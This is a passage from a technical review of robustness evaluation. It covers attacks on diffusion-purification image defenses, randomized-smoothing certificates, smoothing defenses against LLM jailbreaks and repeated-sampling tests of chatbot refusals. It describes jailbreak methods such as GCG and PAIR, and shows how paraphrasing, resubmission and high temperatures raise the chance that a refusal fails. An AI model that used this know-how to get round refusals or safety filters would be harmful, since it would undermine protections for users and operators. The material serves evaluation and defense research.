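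Even these drops reflect more than the gradient repair. The two papers used different attack algorithms, step counts and image samples, and slightly different defenses. Wang and colleagues ran DiffPure with 20 denoising steps, while Kassis and colleagues kept the original 100. Li and colleagues found that cutting the steps from 100 to ten lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 45.8% to 41.0%. Wang and colleagues' version was therefore probably easier to attack, so the repair may have strengthened the attack by more than the raw difference suggests.

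With one run per image, the repaired gradients barely improved the attack on DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues measured 48.1% on the smaller classifier, about the same as Lee and Kim's 2023 result, although the newer attack took only ten steps instead of 200. The estimate for GDMP fell more clearly, from 24.5% to 19.5%, because Kassis and colleagues' code includes the gradients that pass through the steering.

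Most of the fall to 17.2% appeared when they changed the scoring. Like Wang and colleagues, they check for success at every step, so this figure includes errors that happened by chance during the search. They also ran a test that avoids this problem, following a protocol from Yiming Liu and colleagues. They ran the attack for 20 steps, then purified only the final image, 20 times, and counted any error as a success for the attack. On the larger classifier, DiffPure kept 35.2%, about twice as much as in the main test, even though 20 runs give more chances of an error than the main test's ten. The gap could come from the shorter attack or from the chance errors in the main test. Running the final images of the main test's 100-step attack through the defense another ten times would separate these two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

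Kassis and colleagues also varied the number of runs per step. DiffPure's worst-of-N robustness was 35.2% with one run, 17.2% with ten and 17.6% with 128. Robustness rose by one image between ten runs and 128, although Kassis and colleagues describe a consistent decline. About one image in six passed all 128 runs at each of 100 steps, or roughly 12,800 runs per image. For those images p must have stayed very low throughout the attack, so DiffPure did protect them against this search.

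Majority-vote robustness rose from 39.5% with ten copies to 47.7% with 128, even though the second attack also averaged its gradients over 128 draws. Purifying each image took about 27 seconds with 128 copies, compared with 6.5 seconds with ten.

The estimate for MimicDiffusion fell the most. Its designers reported 92.7% robust accuracy on the smaller classifier, and Kassis and colleagues reduced it to 2.7%. The lower figure is the worst of 128 runs at each step, and they give no worst-of-128 figure without an attack. By majority vote, a much less strict metric, MimicDiffusion kept 25.8%, which is still 67 points below the original figure. The original figure was therefore badly wrong, although 2.7% exaggerates the size of the error.

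### One factor at a time

The table shows pairs of results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The two results in each pair come from the same paper and differ, as far as possible, in only one factor. The budget is 8/255 unless the row gives another.

| Factor | Change | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adjoint to surrogate, single run | 74.4% | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| Gradient | Surrogate to exact, ten-run vote | 43.8% | 39.5% | Kassis and colleagues |
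| Attack | AutoAttack to PGD, surrogate gradients | 63.6% | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| Metric | Average to worst of ten, no attack | 91.0% | 76.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Metric | Average to worst of ten, DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| Classifier | Smaller to larger, single run | 46.8% | 51.1% | Lee and Kim |
| Budget | 4/255 to 8/255, average | 66.6% | 42.5% | Wang and colleagues |
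| Budget | 4/255 to 8/255, worst of ten | 35.2% | 22.7% | Wang and colleagues |

The second row is weaker evidence than the first. Its gap of 4.3 points is 11 images out of 256, about one standard error assuming the two results are independent. Kassis and colleagues call this gap unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better. Their conclusion is probably right, since the drop from 51.1% to 45.8% between Lee and Kim's test and Li and colleagues' test also supports it, with twice as many images.

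Results for the larger classifier show roughly how much of the fall came from better attacks and how much came with stricter scoring. With one run per image, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 71.3% in the original evaluation, 51.1% with surrogate gradients and 45.8% with exact ones. Kassis and colleagues reported a worst-of-ten accuracy of 17.2%. Better attacks thus account for about 25 of the 54 points, and the other 29 came with the switch to worst-of-ten scoring at every step. Up to 14 of those 29 may be ordinary error, because DiffPure's worst-of-ten accuracy is 14 points below its average even with no attack. The split is approximate because the papers used different images and the switch to worst-of-ten scoring also came with a change of attack.

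Some similar-looking figures are not comparable. Li and colleagues give 42.2% for DiffPure in one table, close to the 42.5% from DiffHammer, but their figure is for a faster version with five denoising steps and a different sampler. Kassis and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 89.1% beside the worst-of-ten figure of 17.2%. Subtracting the two gives a drop of 72 points, but the clean accuracy comes from one run per image. Using Wang and colleagues' worst-of-ten baseline of 76.6% instead gives a drop of about 59 points.

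### A different limit on the attacker

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that defeats majority voting. They reasoned that ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, and that DiffPure's noise easily covers such changes. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters, with weights optimized separately at every pixel, so the changes spread over whole neighbourhoods. On CIFAR-10, with a vote over 128 copies, the attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 2.7% on the smaller classifier and 3.1% on the larger one, and GDMP's to 0.4% or less.

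These figures do not belong in the table above because the attack is not restricted to the 8/255 budget. Instead, it limits LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares how a neural network represents two images, to 0.05. A single pixel can change by much more than 8/255 if the image as a whole still looks similar. The fall from 47.7% to 3.1% under a 128-copy vote therefore reflects both a new attack and a new limit.

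The same attack reduced accuracy to 0.8% when Kassis and colleagues combined DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier. The limit on image changes may therefore be loose enough for the attack to defeat most current defenses, in which case the result does not show a weakness specific to purification. The result still matters to anyone deploying a defense, since real attackers need not keep pixel changes within 8/255.

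Kassis and colleagues conclude that current diffusion purification is not a viable defense. They support this with a theorem that an attack with correct gradients changes the distribution of images the purifier produces, so the purifier no longer returns natural images. This counters an earlier argument that purified images must look natural whatever the input. However, the theorem does not establish how far an attacker can shift that distribution within a given budget, and the only evidence on that is the measured results.

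### Attackers who know the random draw

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tried to separate the protection due to randomness from the protection due to the purifier itself. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the attack used one random draw per step and 59.3% when it averaged over several. Accuracy fell to 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed random numbers. Liu and Wei regard the 23.7% as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. They cite a similar test by another group that gave 16.8%.

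The experiment shows that hiding the draw makes an attack much harder, but the difference may not all be gradient masking. An attacker who knows the draw can fit the perturbation to it, while an attacker on the real system needs one perturbation that works for many draws. Even the best such perturbation can succeed less often than one fitted to a known draw, as in the earlier example of a system that picks one of two classifiers at random. Part of the gap between 59.3% and 23.7% may therefore be real protection for a system that draws fresh noise each time, but part is certainly due to a weak attack, because other researchers reached 46% or less without knowing the draw.

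To support their view, Liu and Wei measured how similar the perturbations are. Perturbations fitted to two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and perturbations from averaged gradients had a correlation of 0.17 with those fitted to a particular draw. They take the second number as evidence that averaging performs poorly, but it mostly reflects how much the best perturbations differ between draws. If the best directions for separate draws have a correlation of 0.08 with each other, no single direction can have an average correlation above about 0.28 (the square root of 0.08) with all of them, and averaging gets more than halfway to that limit.

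Liu and Wei explain the remaining robustness more convincingly. They found that purification moves an attacked image further from the clean one, from an average distance of 1.1 to 3.6, although designers had assumed it moves the image closer. With the random numbers fixed, however, purification shrinks the differences between nearby inputs to about a quarter of their size, which also shrinks the attacker's perturbation. Adding more noise before denoising increases this effect. Robust accuracy with fixed randomness rose from 0.1% at ten noise steps to 23.7% at 100 and 35.3% at 150.

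### Purification compared with other defenses

Adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy than DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In Lee and Kim's PGD tests on the smaller classifier, one adversarially trained network had 66.0% robust accuracy, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure. Their improved purifier, which cleans each image eight times with increasing amounts of noise and averages ten such runs, reached 55.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the same approach reached 42.2% and the best of three adversarially trained networks reached 39.1%, although the attack took only 20 steps.

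Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier made it less robust. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure lowered one such classifier's robustness from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with twice as many noise steps. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier with 60.0% robustness on its own. Adding DiffPure reduced its average robustness to about 52% and its worst-of-ten robustness to about 35%. The classifier alone is deterministic, so its 60.0% also holds for ten attempts.

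Researchers keep proposing new purifiers. Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model, ADBM, specifically to remove adversarial perturbations. It kept 47.7% accuracy at 8/255, against 42.2% for DiffPure with the same five-step sampler, but both figures come from single-run scoring and would probably be lower under worst-of-ten scoring. *FlowPure* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with a continuous normalizing flow, another kind of generative model, and *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise. *FlowPure* acknowledges that earlier work often overestimated purification and calls DiffHammer the state-of-the-art attack. However, the original DiffHammer code has a gradient fault that will affect any test of a diffusion purifier that uses it.

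The best evidence for purification comes from attacks that a defense was not trained against. Li and colleagues tested networks adversarially trained only on perturbations with a limit on each pixel. The strongest kept 70.7% accuracy under that limit, but 8.5% under a limit on the total change (an ℓ₁ budget of 12) and 29.0% under a limit on the overall distance (an ℓ₂ budget of 1). DiffPure kept 42.2%, 44.3% and 60.8% on the same three attack types, and ADBM did slightly better on all three. An operator who cannot predict the form of an attack might reasonably prefer the purifier, at least if attackers get only one try.

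Purification also did well against attackers who cannot compute gradients. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues tried three attacks that use only the system's outputs and one that reuses perturbations made for an undefended network. DiffPure's accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 93.0%, compared with 93.9% on unaltered images. The best adversarially trained network averaged 77.8% over the same four attacks. Two of the attacks search for up to 5,000 steps. Given the high figures, Li and colleagues probably did not count accidental errors during these searches, though such errors would count against a live system.

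## Proving a robustness bound from random samples

Each better attack on DiffPure lowered its measured robustness, and no attack can show how much lower it could go. Randomized smoothing can provide a lower bound. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, counts the labels the classifier assigns to them, and uses the counts to prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the most common label. This proof, called a certificate, also covers alterations that no attacker has tried.

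### From label counts to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + ε) = c )

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each colour value. Suppose the top label at x has a probability of at least p_lower, and p_lower is above one half. Then g returns the same label for every image whose distance from x is less than the certified radius

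R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_lower)

Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 2.33. Distance means the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

The proof looks for the classifier that would suffer most from an alteration. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability p_lower in the original cloud, the one that does worst in the shifted cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability of giving that label falls to

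Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_lower) − d/σ )

which reaches one half exactly at d = R. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the result needs no assumptions about the network or the attack. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_lower alone.

The theorem allows f itself to be random, so it can apply to diffusion purification. Apart from a change of scale, DiffPure's first step adds Gaussian noise, and the denoiser and classifier that follow can serve as f. A vote over many purified copies can therefore be certified. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser in a smoothed classifier and certified more images than earlier work that used purpose-built denoisers.

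### The procedure and its sample-size ceiling

Nobody can compute the top label's probability exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Turn the count into p_lower with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound at 99.9% confidence.
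4. Return the label and its radius if p_lower is above one half, and otherwise abstain.

The second set of samples has to be fresh because a label can lead in the first set by chance. Picking the wrong label in step 1 does little harm, because p_lower then almost always falls below one half and the procedure abstains.

If 80% of 100,000 copies get the chosen label, the radius is 0.83σ. With 80 out of 100 copies it is only about 0.39σ, and with fewer than 66 out of 100 the procedure abstains. Even if all n copies agree, p_lower can be no higher than 0.001^(1/n), which puts a ceiling on the radius:

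| Copies, all with the same label | p_lower | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. The ceiling on the certified radius applies even to a perfectly robust classifier that gives every input the same label. It also causes the sudden drop to zero in their plots of certified accuracy. At σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, for example, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95.

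More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but obscures the image. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified to a radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% correctly, and 12% had a certified radius of at least 3. Cohen and colleagues trained the underlying classifier on noisy images because a classifier trained only on clean images often misclassifies noisy ones.

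### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to g, the ideal classifier that takes the most probable label over all possible noise. A deployed system that runs f once, or votes over a few runs, can fail well inside the certified radius. Suppose σ is 0.5 and p_lower is 99%, so that R is 1.16, and the certified label is correct. The formula from the proof then gives these worst cases:

| Size of the alteration | One run fails | At least one of ten runs fails | An 11-run vote fails |
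|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 62% | 0.02% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 99% | 19% |
| 1.16 | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |

The same formula can certify a single-run system, but over a shorter distance. To keep the failure probability per attempt at or below 1%, the worst-case probability of the certified label must stay at or above 99%, instead of one half. This reduces the maximum distance that 100,000 samples can certify from 3.81σ to 1.49σ. If the failure probability must be at or below 0.01%, the maximum is about 0.09σ.

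Cohen and colleagues also give a procedure for everyday predictions that needs less computation. It uses as few as 100 noisy copies and abstains unless one label is clearly ahead. The chance that it returns a label other than g's is at most 0.1% per submission, however few copies it uses. But an attacker can make it abstain most of the time by altering an image so that two labels are almost tied. Even on unaltered ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

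The certification procedure has a 0.1% chance of error for each input, so an evaluator who runs it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images should expect up to ten radii that are too large.

The choice of norm also matters. According to Cohen and colleagues, an ℓ₂ radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by the usual 8/255 produces an ℓ₂ distance of 1.74. On a colour image 224 pixels wide, a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over every value changes each one by about a third of a colour level.

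A certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns one fixed label with probability 75% for every input. It would get a certificate everywhere and be wrong most of the time. An evaluator with labelled test images can count only the certificates for correct labels, but the operator of a live system has no labels to check against, and an image that an attacker has already altered can get a certificate for the wrong label. The paper adds that operators should not publish certificates, because they show attackers where not to search.

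### Are certificates worth their cost?

Kassis and colleagues exclude certified versions of diffusion purification from their tests. They object that the guarantees hold only for small ℓ₂ changes, that thousands of samples per input require too much computation, and that people may fail to notice changes well beyond the certified radius. Their low-frequency attack, which has no per-pixel budget, illustrates the last point.

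Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, while the everyday procedure with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure took about 27 seconds for 128 copies. At that speed, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies would take almost six hours. However, an evaluator has to certify only a sample of test images, and Cullen and colleagues note that the runs are easy to divide among many processors.

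The main argument for certificates is that a better attack cannot invalidate them. The random-transformation defense that Sitawarin and colleagues tuned had no certificate, and their improved attack removed most of its measured accuracy. The 49% accuracy that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet holds against any future attack on g within a radius of 0.5, apart from the small chance of sampling error. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the robustness of g and accuracy under attack is an upper limit, so reporting both gives a range, provided they refer to the same classifier, norm and budget.

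### Cheaper certificates

Stopping early can save samples. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that ten samples may be enough to show that an image will not reach a given radius, so the rest of a 100,000-sample budget would be wasted. To keep early stopping from raising the error rate, Voráček checks only when the number of samples reaches a power of two and allows the k-th check an error rate of α/(k(k + 1)). These rates add up to α, the total permitted error rate.

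On CIFAR-10, this method needed an average of 635 samples to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, and 2,670 at radius 2. A variant based on a betting game needed 531 and 2,130. The guarantee is as strong as before, but the method tests only a single radius and doesn't increase the largest radius that can be proved.

Two methods from 2026 save more computation by giving up part of the guarantee. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. It then compares the surrogate's predictions with real votes on held-out images and subtracts a safety margin from every later prediction. One pass through the surrogate replaces 10,000 noisy runs, and certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the full procedure on four datasets. Including training, *RRISE* must process 50,000 to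 100,000 inputs before it uses less total computation than full sampling, and about 200,000 before it uses less than methods that adapt the number of samples.

Park and colleagues allow a 25% chance of error in their main comparison, rather than the usual 0.1%, although they also test stricter levels. The error rate is also an average over inputs that resemble the held-out images, so it does not cover images chosen by an attacker, which do not resemble them. The certificate shows that g keeps its label near a clean image, but the deployed system answers with the surrogate, an ordinary network that an attacker can target directly. The method is therefore better suited to evaluators estimating radii for many ordinary images than to operators facing attackers.

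*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the noisy runs by treating the network as linear around the input. The method calculates how noise would spread through this linear version and draws samples from the resulting distribution of label probabilities. This cuts computation nearly tenfold and makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The paper describes the guarantee as formal, but its confidence bound covers only the sampling error, and drawing more samples cannot correct an error in the linear approximation. That approximation is meant for small noise, and at σ = 0.25 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ₂ length of about 14, many times the radius the method certifies.

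### Smoothing guarantees for language models

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, so smoothing methods for language models hide or replace tokens at random and measure an attack's size by the number of tokens it changes. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify a safety detector, a model that labels requests as harmful or harmless. They also consider certifying a model's answers, but expect that to be difficult in practice.

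In one version, the defense masks each token independently with probability β. If an attacker changes d tokens, all of them are masked with probability βᵈ, and the detector then sees the same text as before the attack. The probability that it flags the altered request is therefore at least

p_lower − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1, this is at most 10% after one changed token and 1% after two, so a majority threshold of one half could not certify even one change. Chen and colleagues instead count a request as harmful if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of its masked versions. With a million samples per request, that threshold allows a radius of at most four tokens. The average radius for a detector based on GPT-4o was 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. For a Llama-3-8B detector, raising the threshold to 10% or 50% reduced the average radius to zero.

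The low threshold makes this certificate almost useless for a detector that runs once per request. Within the certified radius, the detector might flag an altered request in about one run in 22,000, and an operator would need about 65,000 runs for a 95% chance of at least one flag. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set.

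The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed. Chen and colleagues annotated their test set and found that a typical request can lose its harmful meaning after about three well-chosen changes, so no correct detector could have a much larger radius. But an attacker can rephrase a request to change nearly every token without changing its meaning.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, show the model random selections of k of the request's N tokens and take a majority vote between refusing and complying. They assume that the attacker can change at most R tokens of the request and cannot change the system prompt or chat template. They fine-tune the model on partly hidden requests, because an ordinary model handles missing tokens badly. In their tests, the success rate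 of one type of attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

However, their formula for the certified radius appears to be wrong. It certifies R changes if the margin between the two outcomes exceeds 1 − 2P₀, where P₀ is the probability that none of the changed tokens is visible. When half the tokens are hidden, P₀ is one half for a single change, so the formula certifies any majority against one change. Suppose the model refuses whenever one particular word is visible, and in 2% of the other cases, so that it refuses 51% of the time. If the attacker replaces that word with one that makes the model comply, refusals can fall to 1%. By the same reasoning as for masking, the margin has to exceed 2 − 2P₀, which is impossible even for one change unless more than half the tokens are hidden. The error would affect the certified radii but not the measured attack rates.

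SmoothLLM, an earlier defense, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), gives its guarantee in full. For example, if each altered copy has an 80% chance of resisting the attack, at least five out of ten copies resist with probability 99.4%. The proof derives the chance for a single copy by assuming that the attacker's added text stops working once any k of its characters change. The guarantee does not cover text that survives such changes. Even under the assumption, a 0.6% failure rate gives an attacker an even chance of success after about 109 submissions, if each one gets fresh random changes.

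*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. The success rate of attacks falls gradually as more characters change, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and fits the guarantee to data from two known attacks. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, and PAIR rewrites the request in ordinary language. The new bound is more realistic for those two attacks, but a different attack could have a higher ε.

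*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defenses in general and a method that works on closed models. Chatbot users can type anything, so a guarantee for a chatbot still has to assume either a limit on the attacker's changes or something about how noise affects attacks.

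## Testing language-model refusals by repeated sampling

Evaluators who cannot prove a limit on a chatbot's failures can still estimate p, its per-attempt failure probability on a given harmful request. They send the request many times, each time in a new conversation, and calculate the fraction of answers that comply. The estimate applies to that request under the settings of the test.

### Setting up the test and reporting it

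The settings matter because p depends on the whole system, not only on the model. In their position paper, Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B under six configurations that a careful researcher might choose. With a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests. This range came from differences in the chat template that marks who is speaking, the filter on the attacker's characters and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Without a system prompt, it succeeded on 47%.

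A system prompt can also make a model safer. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A test that omits those instructions measures a different system from the one people use on claude.ai.

An evaluator should therefore fix these settings before the test, match them to the deployed product and publish them with the results:

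- the model version and the test dates, since a developer may update a hosted model
- the system prompt and chat template
- the temperature, top-p, any other sampling limits and the maximum answer length
- the serving software and numerical precision
- any filters that screen requests or answers outside the model

The results should show how p varies between requests. Suppose an evaluator sends 300 requests 200 times each and gets these counts:

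| Harmful answers out of 200 | Number of requests | Share of all harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 0% |
| 1 | 20 | 2% |
| 2 | 20 | 4% |
| 10 | 15 | 16% |
| 150 | 5 | 78% |

The average failure rate is 1.6%. Researchers who study attacks often report the attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N), the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@N equals one minus worst-of-N robustness. Here ASR@10 is 4.7%, using the unbiased formula for M attempts given earlier, and ASR@200 is 20%.

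If the developer fixes the five worst requests, the average falls from 1.6% to 0.35%, but ASR@200 falls only from 20% to 18%. Someone who sees only the average would think most of the problem was gone. Each of the 240 requests with no failures also needs an upper bound on its failure rate, which is 1.5% at 95% confidence.

### What a greedy answer can show

Greedy decoding produces only one of an enormous number of possible answers, and that answer may not be typical. If the greedy answer is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 90%, sampling at temperature 1 would produce the same text about once in 38,000 attempts. Many of the other answers may also be refusals, but the greedy answer cannot show how many.

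Greedy decoding can overstate or understate how often a model refuses. If a model opens with a refusal 51% of the time and complies otherwise, it will appear to always refuse under greedy decoding, and if the percentages are reversed, it will appear to always comply.

Angell and colleagues, whose result for Llama-3.1-8B appeared earlier, compared greedy and sampled answers on five open models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without adding any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1.0. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

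| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is ASR@10,000, so it does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B often complies. A request with a p of 0.01% has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000. The columns also differ in both decoding method and number of answers, and the table does not separate these effects.

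Some of the rarest "harmful" answers may be judge errors. But the same judge flagged answers from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of the requests, so judge errors can't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B unless the judge is much less reliable on Llama's answers.

The ranking of the models also depended on the number of answers sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but to more of them after 1,000 answers per request. The other three models kept their places, and Olmo-3-7B looked safest in both columns. An evaluator choosing between Llama and Qwen would need to know how many attempts to expect.

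Repeatedly sampling answers to one wording of a request still misses much of the variation. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and estimated p for each paraphrase by importance sampling. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, p was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst paraphrase. An attacker would need about 3,500 attempts for an even chance of success with the original wording, but only one or two with that paraphrase. This example uses the highest of 25 estimates, so the change is larger than would be typical. A test that aims to cover what users may ask should therefore sample paraphrases as well as answers, and group the paraphrases by request when calculating error bars.

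### Why temperature 0 can still vary

At temperature 0, five runs of the same prompt should in theory give the same text, but they can differ because graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on which other requests they are processing. Each addition is rounded, so a different order can change the last digits of the sum. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that change can decide which one the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

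*The Instability of Safety*, in the version revised in October 2026, compared five greedy answers to each of 876 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Changes in the text usually didn't affect the judge's decision, which differed between the five answers for only 5.1% of prompts with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the serving software it used, a greedy answer could also depend on what was already in the system's cache.

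The judge also adds variation. It gave mixed labels for nine of the 154 prompts on which Qwen's five responses were identical. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 changes of decision at temperature 0. By the same calculation, it would account for only one or two of Llama's roughly 45 changes, so most of those came from the model and its serving software.

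An operator who sets the temperature to 0 should not assume that resubmitting a request is useless to an attacker. To test this, an evaluator can send each request several times under normal server load and compare the responses before judging them.

### How temperature changes refusals

*The Instability of Safety* tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters at four temperatures, sampling five answers per prompt at each temperature. The judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. A prompt counts as a flip if its five answers do not all get the same label.

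| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The flip rate differs from the failure rate because a prompt that always gets a harmful answer never flips, and a change from refusal to partial help counts as much as a change from refusal to full compliance. Over all 20 answers per prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped when the three labels were kept separate, but only 11.4% did when partial help counted as a refusal. The flip rate also grows with the number of answers per prompt.

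The share of answers that complied was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, even though more prompts received mixed decisions at higher temperatures. The paper suggests that some answers at temperature 1.0 were too incoherent to be helpful. An evaluator who looked only at the average might conclude that a higher temperature was safer and miss the increase in mixed decisions.

The paper's warning that one answer misjudges about 7.5% of prompts applies only to Llama 3.1 8B, with all four temperatures pooled. A prompt counts as misjudged if that answer differs from the model's usual decision, so the figure doesn't measure rare failures. One answer disagreed with the majority of five on 1.3% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 9.7% at temperature 1.0. The majority includes the answer being tested, so agreement is higher than it would be against fresh answers.

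The paper recommends one answer per prompt under greedy decoding, because repeated answers agree so closely. That advice suits a system that will run at temperature 0. For a chatbot that samples at temperature 1.0, greedy decoding is the wrong test setting, even if five greedy answers match.

The paper reports a median of two expected attempts for an attacker who resubmits a prompt until the model fully complies. This median covers only the 454 prompt-model pairs, about 13% of the total, that produced at least one compliant answer in 20. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of compliance per attempt would almost never enter that group, so the median describes the prompts for which refusals failed easily.

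Stability also depended on the type of request. For Llama, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers to each had the same label. The figure was 22% for prompts about hacking and zero for the 15 prompts about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore concerned requests on which developers may disagree, and a benchmark with fewer copyright prompts would probably have shown less of it. The test also used no system prompt and no adversarial rewording.

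Above temperature 1, the effect of temperature depends heavily on how the software limits unlikely tokens, so a temperature setting means little unless those limits are also known. In the earlier example of a model whose first token is a refusal 99% of the time, raising the temperature to 2.0 increases the probability of a compliant opening from 1% to 9%. If the software then applies a top-p threshold of 0.8, it removes the compliant opening, because the refusal alone has a probability of 91%.

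Howard and colleagues tested seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. They selected the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and drew ten answers to each at higher temperatures. On average, 91.9% of the answers at temperature 2.0 were still coherent refusals. The share of these prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers was much higher than that average suggests:

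| Temperature | Lowest of the seven models | Highest of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.2% | 17.2% |
| 1.5 | 5.9% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 14.5% | 38.2% |

Not all of these non-refusals are harmful, because models also refuse some harmless questions. In one of the three prompt sets, 200 prompts called for a refusal but Gemma-4-E2B refused 221, so at least 21 of its refusals were unnecessary. The models are also difficult to compare, because six of the seven used the sampling limits that their developers supply or recommend, while Llama-3.1-8B used a different method. Under its default limit, 99.97% of its answers at temperature 2.0 were gibberish, which is why the method was changed.

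Howard and colleagues propose that the system begin each answer with greedy decoding and continue that way if the opening looks like a refusal. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples normally. At temperature 2.0, this reduced the share of prompts that got at least one non-refusal in ten answers to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The method works much like fixing the random draw in an image classifier, but it adds no protection for requests that the model doesn't already refuse under greedy decoding.

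### More answers or a better prompt

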